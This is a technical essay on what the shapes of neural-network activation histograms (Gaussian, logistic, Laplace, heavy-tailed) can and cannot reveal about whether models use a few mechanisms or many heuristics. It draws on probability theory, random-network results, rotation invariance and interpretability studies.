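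If the sums converge to a limiting distribution, it is infinitely divisible. Any infinitely divisible distribution can also occur as a limit, because for every n it can be split into n independent, identically distributed parts, which shrink toward zero as n grows. Adding many independent rules, each almost always close to zero, can therefore produce a Laplace, logistic or Gaussian histogram.

What singles out the Gaussian is a slightly stronger condition. Khachatryan (2023), in *On Khinchin's theorem about the special role of the Gaussian distribution*, recalls a theorem from a 1938 book by the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Khinchin. Suppose that a sequence of sums of independent contributions has a limit that is more than a single point. The limit is Gaussian if and only if, for every ε above zero,

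P(maxᵢ |Cᵢ| ≥ ε) → 0.

This condition puts the maximum inside the probability, so the largest contribution must be small on nearly all inputs, even if a different contribution is largest each time. The earlier condition only requires each contribution, taken separately, to be small on nearly all inputs. The n rules that each fire on one input in n meet the earlier condition but fail this one, because at least one of them fires on about 63% of inputs.

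Khinchin's theorem assumes nothing about variance, so it gives the right answer in some cases where kurtosis is badly misleading. Suppose the k-th contribution is +1 or −1 at random, plus a rare jump of +k or −k that happens with probability 1/k². For a thousand contributions, the excess kurtosis of the sum is about 83, but on 97% of draws no jump is larger than the spread of the ordinary part. That percentage rises towards 100 as more contributions are added. The sum converges to a Gaussian with half the calculated variance, because the other half comes from jumps that almost never occur. Khachatryan uses this distinction to interpret Lindeberg's condition: Khinchin's condition is enough to make the limit Gaussian, while Lindeberg's also ensures that no variance is lost to ever rarer and larger events.

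A formula describes every infinitely divisible distribution. It uses the characteristic function, the average of e^(itY) for each real number t, which fixes the distribution completely. The characteristic function of an independent sum is the product of those of its parts. As *High-dimensional limits arising from hyperbolic Poisson k-plane processes* (2025) sets out, three ingredients determine an infinitely divisible distribution: a drift γ, a Gaussian variance a, and a Lévy measure ν. Written out in one standard form, this Lévy–Khintchine formula is

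E[e^(itY)] = exp( iγt − at²/2 + ∫ (e^(itx) − 1 − itx·1(|x| ≤ 1)) ν(dx) ).

For a network, we can read ν as the average number of contributions of each size per input. The drift is a constant shift, and a accounts for the contributions too small to notice individually. For a Gaussian, ν is zero. Every other member of the family has some contributions that remain individually visible, no matter how finely the sum is divided.

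### The Laplace and the logistic taken apart

The Laplace distribution can be split by hand. With scale b, it is the distribution of the difference between two independent exponential variables, each with mean b. An exponential variable is in turn a sum of n independent gamma variables with shape 1/n and scale b. Pair each gamma from the first exponential with one from the second, and the Laplace value becomes a sum of n independent, identically distributed differences. In characteristic functions,

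1/(1 + b²t²) = [(1 + b²t²)^(−1/n)]ⁿ,

and the expression in square brackets belongs to one such difference. This works for two parts, for a thousand or for a billion. Each part has an excess kurtosis of 3n, so the kurtosis rule gives 3n/n = 3 every time, as it must.

With n = 1,000, the parts are very unequal on any single input, even though they are all alike and each has a thousandth of the variance, as the purest form of the many-heuristics account seems to describe. On average, only about three of the thousand are larger than a tenth of the total's standard deviation, and values that large supply about 99% of the variance. On roughly one input in five, some single part exceeds the total's standard deviation. These figures barely change if there are a million parts instead of a thousand. If the total were made up of a thousand equal Gaussian parts, one of them would have to land more than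 31 of its own standard deviations from zero to exceed the total's standard deviation, which in practice never happens.

The logistic distribution, the closest match to most of the Pythia histograms, is even more instructive because it has two natural decompositions that point opposite ways. With scale 1 its characteristic function is

πt/sinh(πt) = 1/(1 + t²) × 1/(1 + t²/4) × 1/(1 + t²/9) × …

Every factor is the characteristic function of a Laplace variable, with scales 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, so a logistic value is a sum of independent Laplace contributions of shrinking size. The first contributes 61% of the variance, the second 15% and the third 7%, and the effective number of contributions is exactly 2.5. Someone who found this structure inside a network would call it a few dominant mechanisms and many minor ones. But each Laplace contribution is also a sum of a million independent, identically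 distributed parts. Grouping one part from each Laplace contribution makes the same logistic value a sum of a million independent, identically distributed contributions, each with a millionth of the variance.

The two constructions produce the same distribution, with the same centre, tails and moments, so more data or a better curve fit could not tell them apart. That would require looking at the contributions themselves.

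### Which part of Roger's reading survives

Roger's reading is partly right. Suppose the histogram shows one coordinate across inputs, the contributions to that coordinate are independent, and the histogram's tails are clearly exponential. If the largest contribution were negligible on nearly every input, the sum would be close to Gaussian. So on some inputs a single contribution must be large compared with the sum's usual spread. This rules out the idea that every answer combines thousands of comparable, independent rules that all contribute every time.

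The histogram doesn't show whether the same contribution is large each time. In the first decomposition of the logistic it usually is, while in the second each of a million parts is large only on its own rare occasions. The second is close to what many people mean by a bag of heuristics. A model might have one narrow rule for the Eiffel Tower, another for the Colosseum and a separate one for every other landmark, each contributing nothing on almost all texts and a large amount on a few. Such a model would have long tails but no general mechanism. By contrast, a single mechanism that acts on every input with a Gaussian-distributed strength would give a perfect bell curve. A long tail is therefore weak evidence for a few mechanisms over many heuristics if the heuristics can be specialised.

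The number of specialised rules that contribute to one coordinate at once determines how much they weaken Roger's evidence. Exponential tails are expected if only two or three do. If several hundred independent rules make contributions of comparable size, the histogram would be near-Gaussian, and Roger's objection to that version stands.

Theorists of very wide networks have found the same dividing line. Radford Neal observed in 1995 that when a network's weights are independent Gaussian draws, each hidden unit's contribution becomes negligible as the network widens, so single units can't represent important features of the data. This is related to Millidge and Winsor's puzzle about GPT-2, whose near-Gaussian activations seem to leave no room for specific information. *Deep Neural Networks with Dependent Weights* (Lee, Ayed and colleagues, 2022) changes Neal's assumption by giving every hidden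 unit its own random variance, which scales all the weights leading out of it, and then lets the width go to infinity.

In Lee and colleagues' framework, a hidden layer's largest weights shrink to zero exactly when a certain Lévy measure is zero. If the measure is zero in every hidden layer, the outputs are Gaussian, as in the classical case. If it is not zero in some layer, a few weights stay large at any width, and the outputs are non-Gaussian. Lee and colleagues suggest interpreting the units with large weights as important hidden features.

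They worked through three examples with one hidden layer. In the first, each unit is switched on with probability 2 divided by the width, so about two units are active however wide the network is. In the second, infinitely many units are active, with a few large variances and a long run of rapidly shrinking ones. The outputs have exponential tails in both. The third also has infinitely many active units, but its variances give outputs with the much heavier tails of a Cauchy distribution. In all three, the effect of deleting any fixed fraction of the units, starting with those of smallest variance, vanishes as the width grows, whereas in the Gaussian case it does not.

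The examples support both parts of the verdict on Roger's argument. Non-Gaussian outputs occurred when units mattered individually, and exponential tails occurred both with two active units and with infinitely many. However, the examples concern networks with newly drawn random weights, whereas Roger's argument is about one trained network across many inputs.

### When the variance is infinite

Lindeberg's theorem and the kurtosis rule both assume finite variances. If a distribution's tails are so heavy that its variance is infinite, adding more terms may not bring the sum closer to a Gaussian. Suppose the chance that a contribution exceeds x in size falls as x^(−α). If the tail index α is above 2, the variance is finite and sums of n independent copies approach a Gaussian. At exactly 2, the variance is infinite, but the sums still approach a Gaussian when divided by √(n log n) instead of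 √n. Below 2, the sums must be divided by n^(1/α), and the limit is a non-Gaussian stable law, a distribution that keeps its shape when independent copies are added. The Cauchy distribution is a stable law with α = 1. The average of a thousand independent Cauchy values has the same distribution as one of them, so its histogram can't be used to tell how many values were averaged.

The largest term also explains this behaviour. When α is below 2, the largest of n terms grows as fast as their sum, so Khinchin's condition fails at every n.

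Variance can't be infinite in a model such as GPT-2, because each block rescales the vector it reads to a standard size, which limits what the block can add to the residual stream. Stable laws could still be good approximations over the measured range, but the measurements give little reason to use them. Logistic and Laplace tails fall faster than any power law. Even the Student t curves that Levinson fitted to some Pythia activations, with between 2 and 3.7 degrees of freedom, have a tail index of 2 or more, so sums of independent values from them would approach a Gaussian. The kurtosis rule can't be used for these curves, however, because their theoretical kurtosis is infinite.

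A 2026 post from the Iliad Fellowship, a mentored research programme, proposes the tail index α as a graded measure of sparsity. The measure is based on how much of a list one can reconstruct by keeping only its largest entries. The usual definition counts non-zero entries, which works badly for a network because hardly any of its numbers are exactly zero. If α is below 2, a small fixed number of entries holds a share of the total squared size that does not vanish as the list grows. As α falls towards zero, that share approaches 100%, which matches the usual idea of sparsity. At 2 and above, the list counts as dense.

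The k-th largest of many power-law draws is typically about proportional to k^(−1/α). In an idealised list that follows this pattern exactly, the top entry holds 28% of the total squared size when α = 1.5, and the effective number, computed from squared sizes, is about ten. With α = 1 the figures are 61% and 2.5, and with α = 0.5 they are 92% and 1.2.

The index's scale stops at 2, which limits what it can show about heuristics. Gaussian, logistic and Laplace activations all lie beyond that point and count as dense. A million rules of fixed size that fire once in 1,200,000 inputs also count as dense, though they are sparse in any ordinary sense. The index measures sparsity that comes from enormous differences in size, so it misses rules that are sparse because they rarely fire.

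The post's author is most confident about heavy tails in the spectra of weight matrices and thinks that many reported heavy tails in activations are secondary, since changes to the architecture can reduce some of them and others may be artefacts. The author gives only a 30% chance that another idea in the post, that heavy-tailed noise inside a network pushes it towards discrete features, is usefully true. The author also tried to explain the spectra by treating the individual weights as independent heavy-tailed draws, but gave up because the weights that Millidge and others measured have light tails. A power-law spectrum with light-tailed weights suggests many small correlations among the weights, and the author ends up leaning towards an explanation based on many weak, overlapping interactions.

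## What else produces the same shapes?

A sum can have long tails even if none of its contributions is ever large, because thousands of small contributions can grow and shrink together from one input to the next. Multiplication, random weights and the data itself can also lengthen the tails. A single algorithm can produce a distribution close to a bell curve.

### A scale that varies with the input

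Let Y = S × T, where T is a sum of many small independent contributions and S is a positive factor that depends on the input. Some inputs double every contribution and others halve it. By the central limit theorem T is nearly Gaussian, so Y is a scale mixture, a Gaussian whose spread changes from case to case. Scale T to variance 1 and write W = S² for the variance of Y on a given kind of input. If S and T are independent, E[Y²] = E[W] and E[Y⁴] = 3E[W²], so

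excess kurtosis of Y = 3E[W²]/E[W]² − 3 = 3 Var(W)/E[W]².

The excess kurtosis is three times the square of W's coefficient of variation (its standard deviation divided by its mean). *The kurtosis of normal variance-mean mixtures* (Javed, 2026) derives a general formula for mixtures in many dimensions, of which this is the simplest case.

A coefficient of variation of 0.63 in the variance W is enough to give Y the logistic distribution's excess kurtosis of 1.2. If half the inputs have one standard deviation and half have another, the larger only has to be 2.1 times the smaller to reach that coefficient. A coefficient of 1 gives the Laplace distribution's excess kurtosis of 3, and if W is exponentially distributed, Y is exactly Laplace. A different distribution of W makes Y exactly logistic.

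The number of contributions hardly affects the excess kurtosis of Y. If T has n equal contributions, each with excess kurtosis k, and W has coefficient of variation c, then the excess kurtosis of Y is 3c² + (1 + c²)k/n. With c = 0.63 and Laplace contributions, it is 1.204 for a thousand contributions and 1.200 for a million. If the contributions were fully independent, it would be 0.003 for a thousand.

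In terms of Roger's argument, every contribution is small, but the contributions are not independent, since when one is unusually large, the others are likely to be large too. A routine check for correlation could easily miss this, because the signs of the contributions are unrelated, which makes the correlation between any two zero even though their sizes move together.

Mixing groups with different spreads raises the excess kurtosis most when the group with the larger spread is rare. *Evaluating Gaussianity of heterogeneous fractional Brownian motion* (2025) works out the case of two Gaussians with the same mean. If one variance is ten times the other, the excess kurtosis peaks at about 6, when one value in eleven comes from the wider Gaussian. An even split gives only 2. The excess kurtosis of such a mixture is never negative, so a varying scale cannot explain a histogram with lighter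 tails than a Gaussian.

### Classes of input with different averages

Classes of text may also differ in their average activation. Let M be the mean for the class that an input belongs to, measured from the overall mean, and W the variance within that class. If the values within each class are Gaussian,

excess kurtosis of Y = [κ₄(M) + 6 Cov(M², W) + 3 Var(W)] / Var(Y)²,

where κ₄(M) is M's own excess kurtosis multiplied by its squared variance. The last term is the varying scale again. The middle term is positive when the classes with unusual means also have large spreads. In Javed's setting, for instance, the mean shifts in proportion to the variance. If W is exponential with mean 1 and the mean rises by one for each unit of W, the excess kurtosis goes up from 3 to 5.25 and the histogram becomes lopsided.

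When all classes have the same spread, only κ₄(M) remains. For two classes with frequencies p and 1 − p, the excess kurtosis of M is 1/(p(1 − p)) − 6. The excess kurtosis of Y is this value times the square of the fraction of variance that lies between the classes. It changes from positive to negative as the smaller class's share of inputs rises past about 21%. A class that makes up 2% of inputs, with a mean 3.15 within-class standard deviations from the rest, gives Y an excess kurtosis of about +1.2. Two equally common classes give a negative value, and if they are far enough apart, the histogram has two humps.

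Levinson found a two-humped histogram in the last layer of the smallest Pythia model. Two well-separated groups, both common, would produce this shape. Because Levinson pooled values across coordinates and texts, the groups could be coordinates rather than kinds of text.

### Multiplication

The product of two independent standard Gaussian values has variance 1 and an average fourth power of 3 × 3 = 9, so its excess kurtosis is 6, twice that of a Laplace. Its density has an infinitely tall peak at zero and roughly exponential tails. The product is another scale mixture, in which one factor sets the other's spread. With three factors, the excess kurtosis is 24.

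The feedforward blocks of Llama and Gemma models contain many such products, because each neuron multiplies a gate's output by a second number. An idealised gate passes positive values unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. If the gate's input and the second number are independent standard Gaussians, the gate's output has a mean square of 1/2 and a mean fourth power of 3/2. The product then has a kurtosis of (3/2 × 3)/(1/2)² = 18, or an excess of 15. Real gates are smoother and their inputs are related, so 15 is only a guide.

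A gated neuron with random weights and Gaussian inputs would produce the same sharp peak and long tails as Shabalin and Piotrowski's neuron in Gemma 3 4B, so their histogram is poor evidence that the neuron detects anything in particular. Their separate analysis of the directions it responds to is much better evidence.

Liu and colleagues similarly suggested that the Laplace-like values inside Llama 3 8B could come from multiplying activations by weights. Language model weights are typically Gaussian, and multiplying a Gaussian vector by an independent Gaussian matrix gives a generalised Laplace distribution. They added that weights and activations are clearly not independent in practice. The length of the vector also counts against this explanation. Each output is a sum of d products of two Gaussian values, where d is the vector's length, and its excess kurtosis is 6/d. With d = 2 the output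 is exactly Laplace, but with Llama 3 8B's 4,096 coordinates the excess kurtosis is 0.0015, which is nearly Gaussian. The explanation could work only if a few directions held most of the vector's variance, in which case the effective number of directions would replace d.

Each attention head also multiplies the vectors of earlier tokens by scores it computes from the text. Sakai, Karakida and Imaizumi (2025), in *Infinite-Width Limit of a Single Attention Layer*, proved that the output of an attention layer with random weights stays non-Gaussian even at infinite width, as long as the layer has finitely many heads. The output is Gaussian once the scores are fixed, but the scores are random and set its variance. A head's output has the full variance of a token's vector when the head attends only to that token, and very little when it averages many unrelated tokens.

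If a head did each of these half the time, W would have a coefficient of variation of about 1, and the head's output would have an excess kurtosis of 3. Summing H independent heads divides the excess kurtosis by H, so GPT-2-medium's 16 heads would give about 0.19. This agrees with *Infinite attention* (2020), which proved that the output becomes Gaussian as the number of heads grows.

### Networks that have learned nothing

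A network with random weights has no heuristics or mechanisms, so any shape it produces must have another cause. Theorists fix one input, redraw the weights many times and record the value of one unit. If the layers are infinitely wide, the recorded values are Gaussian. Real layers have finite width, and at finite width the tails of the distribution get longer with depth.

Nica and Ortmann (2026), in *Para-Gaussian Approximations of Random Deep Neural Networks*, set out why. Their main example uses rectified linear units (ReLU), which replace negative values with zero. Each unit adds up n values from the layer below, multiplied by independent Gaussian weights. Given those values, the sum is exactly Gaussian, with a variance proportional to their average square. This average differs from one draw of the weights to the next. The square of a rectified Gaussian has a squared coefficient of variation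 of 5, so the average of n of them has 5/n. The fluctuations multiply from layer to layer, which gives

excess kurtosis at layer ℓ = 3[(1 + 5/n)^ℓ − 1],

with the first layer counted as layer 0. At a width of 100, the units pass the logistic distribution's 1.2 at layer 7 and the Laplace distribution's 3 at layer 15. At a width of 4,096, reaching 1.2 takes 276 layers. For a fixed depth, Nica and Ortmann proved that the distance from a Gaussian shrinks in proportion to 1/n.

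In very deep networks, the central limit theorem creates long tails. The output's variance is a product of many random factors, so its logarithm is a sum that becomes Gaussian. *Precise characterization of the prior predictive distribution of deep ReLU networks* (Noci, Bachmann and colleagues, 2021) derives the exact output distribution at any width and depth, and shows that as depth grows, its moments approach those of a Gaussian whose variance is lognormal.

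Kurtosis describes the size of the deviation but not the form of the far tail. Vladimirova, Verbeek and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding Priors in Bayesian Neural Networks at the Unit Level*, proved that the probability of a value beyond x in layer ℓ, now counting from 1, falls roughly as e^(−x^(2/ℓ)). The first layer is Gaussian, the second has exponential tails, and all later layers are heavy-tailed in the strict sense. When they simulated a 100-layer network with 100,000 draws of the weights, the last layer had an extremely flat tail. Vladimirova, Arbel and Girard (2021), in *Bayesian neural network unit priors and generalized Weibull-tail property*, described the tails more precisely. The exponent is the same at every finite width, but in a wide network the heavy part holds so little probability that a histogram may never show it. The theorem does not cover activation functions with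 bounded output, such as tanh.

Wolinski and Arbel (2025), in *Gaussian Pre-Activations in Neural Networks*, passed one photograph through 100-layer networks with 10,000 different draws of the weights. They checked whether the pre-activations were Gaussian using a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. The test rejected a Gaussian for ReLU networks at widths of 10, 100 and 1,000, but for tanh networks only at a width of 10. They also designed activation functions and weight distributions to keep the pre-activations Gaussian at every depth, which reduced the drift away from a Gaussian but did not stop it.

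This theory applies only partly to trained language models. For any single draw of the weights and any single input, all units in a layer share the same variance, so a histogram pooled over the layer would look Gaussian at any depth. The long tails appear only across draws. Transformers such as GPT-2 also rescale the vector before each block, which removes the accumulated fluctuation in its length. If the vector has a fixed length, its product with a random Gaussian weight vector is exactly Gaussian at any depth. Vladimirova and colleagues remarked that normalisation does not affect the tails, but that can't be true of this kind of rescaling.

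In the Pythia measurements, the residual stream became close to logistic only during training, so random weights alone don't explain that shape. But training could have produced it through a shared scale or classes of text as easily as through a few dominant mechanisms.

### Tails that come from the data

Neuroscientists argued about a similar inference in the 1990s. Horace Barlow, David Field, Nathan Intrator and their colleagues had proposed that neurons in V1, the first visual area of the cortex, are tuned to give sparse outputs with high kurtosis. Such a neuron is nearly silent most of the time and occasionally responds strongly. If all neurons behave this way, only a few are active for any one image, and each active neuron carries a lot of information about the image. Field found that filters shaped like V1 receptive fields have high-kurtosis outputs on natural images, and he took this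 as a sign of an efficient code.

Roland Baddeley objected in 1996 that almost any filter would produce the same high-kurtosis outputs. The local variance of brightness changes across a natural image, from smooth regions such as sky to textured ones such as foliage. A filter that gives zero on a uniform patch therefore has small outputs in smooth regions and large ones in textured regions. Baddeley found that this changing variance alone predicted the output distribution well, including its kurtosis. For example, if a fifth of an image has four times the contrast of the rest, and outputs are Gaussian within each part, the scale-mixture formula gives an overall excess kurtosis of 6.75.

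Baddeley also asked which filters would maximise kurtosis, and found that they did not resemble those in V1. Oriented filters would all be vertical, and centre-surround filters would be as small as possible. Of the filters tested, the one that subtracted one pixel from its neighbour had the highest kurtosis and the worst signal-to-noise ratio. Baddeley accepted that the brain might still use a sparse code, but concluded that high kurtosis was little evidence for it and that a theory of V1 needed other constraints.

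A stronger argument for Field's side came in 1996, when Bruno Olshausen and Field trained an algorithm to represent patches of natural images with few active units. It learned localised, oriented filters like those of V1. The algorithm also had to reconstruct each patch accurately, which is the kind of additional constraint Baddeley had asked for. A set of tiny pixel differences would reconstruct the patches poorly in the presence of noise. After the dispute, the sparse-coding theory was still well supported, but kurtosis alone was not good evidence for it.

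A language model's tails could come from text in the same way, as one commenter guessed in the 2023 exchange. A unit with such tails may be a selective detector, like the curve neuron in InceptionV1, or a filter that detects nothing of interest.

### One algorithm with a nearly Gaussian output

The opposite error is to read a bell curve as a sign of many heuristics. Small networks trained on modular addition provide a counterexample, because researchers know the algorithm they use. Modular addition is clock arithmetic: with a modulus of 113, the sum starts again from zero after 112. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, found that a one-layer transformer gives each candidate answer c to the problem a + b a logit close to

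Σ αₖ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113),

where the sum runs over a few whole-number frequencies k. This formula explained 95% of the variance in the logits. All the waves peak together at the correct answer and largely cancel elsewhere.

For a fixed candidate c, a + b − c modulo 113 takes each value from 0 to 112 equally often as the inputs a and b run over all pairs. A single cosine therefore has a mean square of 1/2 and a mean fourth power of 3/8, so its excess kurtosis is (3/8)/(1/4) − 3 = −1.5. By the kurtosis rule, a sum of n equal, independent cosines has an excess kurtosis of −1.5/n, which is −0.3 for five cosines.

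The main network did use five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. They differ in strength, and they are not fully independent because 42 is three times 14. The unequal amplitudes that Nanda and colleagues measured would alone lower the excess kurtosis to −0.35, but the link between 14 and 42 raises it to −0.29. By this measure, the logit is about four times closer to a Gaussian than a logistic distribution is.

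A close look at the tails would still distinguish the idealised logit from a Gaussian. The logit has only 57 distinct values, the largest of which is 3.1 standard deviations above the mean. The correct answer has this largest value, so it occurs once in 113 cases, whereas only about one in a thousand values from a Gaussian is that high. A histogram with wide bins would hide these differences.

Other networks that use the same algorithm have distributions with different shapes. The networks from four repeat runs used three or four frequencies, and in one of them a single frequency was so strong that the excess kurtosis comes to −0.87. Nanda and colleagues found between two and nine frequencies in other set-ups. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) shows that the learning rule also matters. A network trained on addition modulo 31 with one alternative rule spread its dependence over more frequencies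 than the standard network did.

Adding frequencies does not always bring the logit closer to a Gaussian, because the cosines become less independent. If a network used all 56 available frequencies equally, the waves would cancel almost perfectly everywhere except at the correct answer. The logit would take only two values, and its excess kurtosis would be 108. The same algorithm can therefore give lighter or much heavier tails than a Gaussian, depending only on how many frequencies it uses.

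### Shapes and their possible causes

| Shape | Possible cause | What it implies about the two accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Near Gaussian | Many small, independent contributions | Fits many heuristics |
| Near Gaussian | One algorithm that adds a few waves, as in modular addition | Fits few mechanisms |
| Near Gaussian | Random weights in a very wide network | Neither, since the network has learned nothing |
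| Lighter tails than a Gaussian, or two humps | Two common classes of input with different averages | Fits both |
| Lighter tails than a Gaussian | Two or three bounded contributions | Fits few mechanisms |
| Logistic or Laplace | Small contributions that share a varying scale | Fits many small rules, though not independent ones; a single part with a varying scale looks the same |
| Logistic or Laplace | Independent rules that rarely fire | Fits many specialised heuristics |
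| Exponential tail on one side | One detector of a feature that is rarely clear in the data | Fits few mechanisms, or one rule among many |
| Long tail on one side | A rare class of input with a different average | Fits both |
| Sharp peak at zero with long tails on both sides | Multiplication by a gate | Fits both, and needs no learning |
| Long tails in filter outputs | Local variance that changes across the data | Fits both, and needs no learning |
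| Tails heavier than exponential | Random weights in a deep, narrow network | Neither, since the network has learned nothing |

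## Does the shape belong to the computation, or to the axes and the training method?

Changing the coordinate axes can turn a transformer's long-tailed activation distribution into a nearly Gaussian one without changing the model's output for any input. Researchers have also trained pairs of models that score about the same, one with extreme activation tails and one without.

### Rotating a network without changing it

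A residual-stream vector h is a list of d numbers, each giving the vector's position along one axis. Turning all the axes together gives a different list, Rh, where R is a rotation matrix, which preserves lengths and angles. The transformer can work with the new list if we adjust its weights:

1. Multiply every matrix that writes to the stream, including the table of token vectors, by R.
2. Replace every matrix W that reads from the stream with WRᵀ, where Rᵀ undoes the rotation.

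Each reading matrix then computes WRᵀRh = Wh, as before. The model normalises the vector before each reading. Llama models divide it by the root mean square of its entries, which depends only on the vector's length, so rotation doesn't change it. They then multiply each entry by a learned scale, which we can fold into the next weight matrix before rotating. GPT-2 also subtracts the mean of the entries, and we can fold this into the matrices that write to the stream. The rotation therefore changes only the coordinates of the residual stream, while the logits and the activation of every feedforward neuron stay the same, apart from tiny rounding errors.

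In *SpinQuant*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) used this freedom to make models easier to quantize. They found that the activations Llama 2 7B's blocks read from the residual stream had a kurtosis above 200 in many layers, compared with 3 for a Gaussian. After a random rotation, the kurtosis was about 3 in every layer. A histogram of these activations would show extreme outliers before the rotation and a bell curve after it, although the original and rotated models compute the same function.

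The equivalence holds only at full precision, because rounding depends on the axes. When Liu, Zhao and colleagues quantized 100 randomly rotated copies of the model to four bits, the best copy scored 13 points higher than the worst on reasoning tests.

Inside a feedforward block, by contrast, rotating the inputs to the curved function would change the result, because the function acts on each neuron separately. The neurons therefore form a privileged basis, a set of axes that the architecture treats differently from other directions. After the function has acted, the model can still rotate the neurons' outputs and undo the rotation in the next matrix, the down-projection. But it has to perform this rotation as an extra step, because no earlier matrix can absorb it.

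Sathyanarayanan and Xu (2026), in *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove*, measured the excess kurtosis of the down-projection's inputs before and after rotation in five Llama, Qwen and Gemma models. They computed it within single tokens and left out the first token, whose activations are unusually extreme. They rotated the inputs with Hadamard matrices, which make every new coordinate a sum of all the old ones, each multiplied by +1/√d or −1/√d. The excess kurtosis ranged from 222 to 1,138 before rotation and from −0.25 to −0.06 after a full rotation.

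The kurtosis rule for sums accounts for these numbers. If the signs are random, each new coordinate is a sum of d independent coin flips of different sizes. A coin flip has an excess kurtosis of −2, so

excess kurtosis after rotation = −2 / (effective number) = −2K/d,

where K is the plain kurtosis of the original entries and the effective number treats each squared entry as a variance. Gemma 2 2B had the most extreme inputs, and its down-projection reads 9,216 coordinates. With K at about 1,141, the formula gives −0.25, which matches the lowest value that Sathyanarayanan and Xu measured. The calculation uses nothing about what the network computes, only how many numbers the rotation adds together.

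In one of their models, Qwen3-4B, incomplete mixing left the distribution heavy-tailed. The rotation software had no Hadamard matrix for the model's width of 9,728, so they first rotated 19 blocks of 512 coordinates separately, and the excess kurtosis stayed at 5.86. This rotation can't spread an outlier beyond its own block, so some blocks end up with much larger variance than others, and the pooled values form a scale mixture. With a full-width matrix, the excess kurtosis was −0.10.

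### Why most directions look Gaussian

The histograms above pool the coordinates of one vector. A completely random rotation makes such a histogram close to Gaussian for any vector with many coordinates, even one with a single non-zero entry. The argument about heuristics depends on a different histogram, which shows the values along one direction across many inputs. A bell curve is the usual result here too. Diaconis and Freedman (1984), in *Asymptotics of Graphical Projection Pursuit*, proved that under suitable conditions most projections of high-dimensional data are approximately Gaussian.

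Meckes (2008), in *Quantitative asymptotics of graphical projection pursuit*, sets out the conditions. Take n data vectors x₁, …, xₙ with d coordinates each, and suppose that:

- nearly all the vectors have a squared length close to σ²d, with the same σ;
- nearly all pairs are close to perpendicular, meaning that the product xⱼ·xₖ is small compared with d.

For nearly every direction θ, the histogram of θ·x over all the vectors x approaches a Gaussian with variance σ² as n and d grow.

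The data need not look Gaussian in any other way. For example, the corners of a cube centred on zero meet both conditions. Along each of the cube's axes, the corners take only two values, so their histogram is two spikes. But if the cube has thousands of dimensions, their histogram along a typical direction is close to a bell curve.

A few directions can still be far from Gaussian, but a random search is unlikely to find them. Meckes proved a lower bound on the average number of random directions one must try, and the bound grows exponentially with d. Its constants are too loose for a real model, and the bound doesn't apply to 4,096 coordinates that all vary equally. A weaker result in the same paper does apply. It concerns the average of one fixed smooth function whose absolute value never exceeds 1. For a random direction, the chance that this average differs from its Gaussian value by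 more than 0.2 is below 1%.

Dümbgen and Zerial (2011), in *On Low-Dimensional Projections of High-Dimensional Distributions*, dropped the requirement that all vectors have nearly the same length. They proved that most projections converge to a common shape as d grows exactly when independent vectors are nearly perpendicular and the distribution of W, a vector's squared length divided by d, converges. The common shape is a scale mixture of Gaussians with variance W. It is a single Gaussian only if the lengths are nearly equal.

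In a typical direction, therefore, the excess kurtosis is 3 Var(W)/E[W]², the formula for a shared scale. If the vectors for half the tokens are twice as long as the rest, the excess kurtosis is 1.08, close to the logistic distribution's 1.2, whatever the network is computing. Normalisation makes the lengths nearly equal, so a block's normalised input can have a Gaussian histogram in a direction where the residual stream has long tails.

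Rare features can also affect the distribution along almost every direction. In one of Dümbgen and Zerial's examples, each coordinate is usually zero and occasionally √d, with λ non-zero coordinates per vector on average. W then follows a Poisson distribution with mean λ, and the distribution along a typical direction has an excess kurtosis of 3/λ, the same as that of a sum of rare rules with Gaussian sizes.

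Real activations don't always meet the second condition. *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training* (He, Noci and colleagues, 2024) reports that in one layer of a 1.2-billion-parameter model, the average correlation between vectors for different inputs rose above 0.8 during training. Such vectors share a large common component, so the theorem could apply only after we subtract it.

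Dümbgen and Zerial warned against concluding that a data set is Gaussian because a few projections look normal. The same caution applies to heuristics. We would expect a bell curve along an arbitrary direction under both accounts, so it is hardly evidence for either.

### Looking in chosen directions

If most directions look Gaussian whatever the data, the non-Gaussian ones are more likely to show structure. Independent component analysis (ICA) searches for them. It treats the data as a mixture of hidden sources that vary independently and tries to recover them.

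Suppose that each source has variance 1, and rescale the data so that every direction also has variance 1. The value along a direction is then y = q₁s₁ + q₂s₂ + …, where the s are the sources and the squares of the q sum to 1. If source i has excess kurtosis kᵢ, the kurtosis rule gives

excess kurtosis of y = Σ qᵢ⁴kᵢ.

The excess kurtosis is furthest from zero when the direction isolates a single source, with one q equal to 1 or −1 and the rest zero. An equal mixture of 100 Laplace sources has an excess kurtosis of 0.03, compared with 3 for a single source. The method cannot separate two Gaussian sources, because the joint distribution of two independent Gaussians with equal variance is the same in every direction.

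Strongly non-Gaussian directions in language models often have a recognisable meaning. In 2023, Hiroaki Yamagiwa, Momose Oyama and Hidetoshi Shimodaira applied ICA to word and image embeddings and found interpretable axes that recurred across languages. In 2024, Wes Gurnee and colleagues compared the neurons of GPT-2 models trained from different random starting weights. Between 1% and 5% of neurons consistently fired on the same inputs in different models. Most of these universal neurons had clear interpretations, and their summed inputs tended to have high kurtosis.

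These results support the idea that networks contain separate, meaningful features, but those features could belong to narrow rules or to a general mechanism. A network made of many specialised heuristics would also have many non-Gaussian directions. High kurtosis doesn't guarantee useful content either, as Baddeley showed for image filters. In many language models, some of the most extreme coordinates of the residual stream carry almost no information about the text.

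### Massive activations

In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) called an activation massive if its size exceeds 100 and is at least about 1,000 times the median in its layer. Llama 2 7B had at most four massive activations among about 40,000 values. They lay on two fixed coordinates, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. The four largest values listed in the paper for this model are 2,622, 1,547, 802 and 477. Adding four values of this size to 40,000 Gaussian activations would raise the kurtosis to about 21,000.

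The researchers then tried ablation, which means removing or replacing part of a network to see how its output changes. When they set the four values to zero in the layer where they first appeared, the model's average accuracy on five tests fell from 69% to 37%, and its perplexity became infinite. Zeroing the same number of median-sized activations did no harm. Fixing the massive activations at their averages over 100 texts also did no harm. Perplexity on one data set stayed at 5.47, and accuracy changed by 0.01 points. The model therefore works with these values held constant, as long as they are large.

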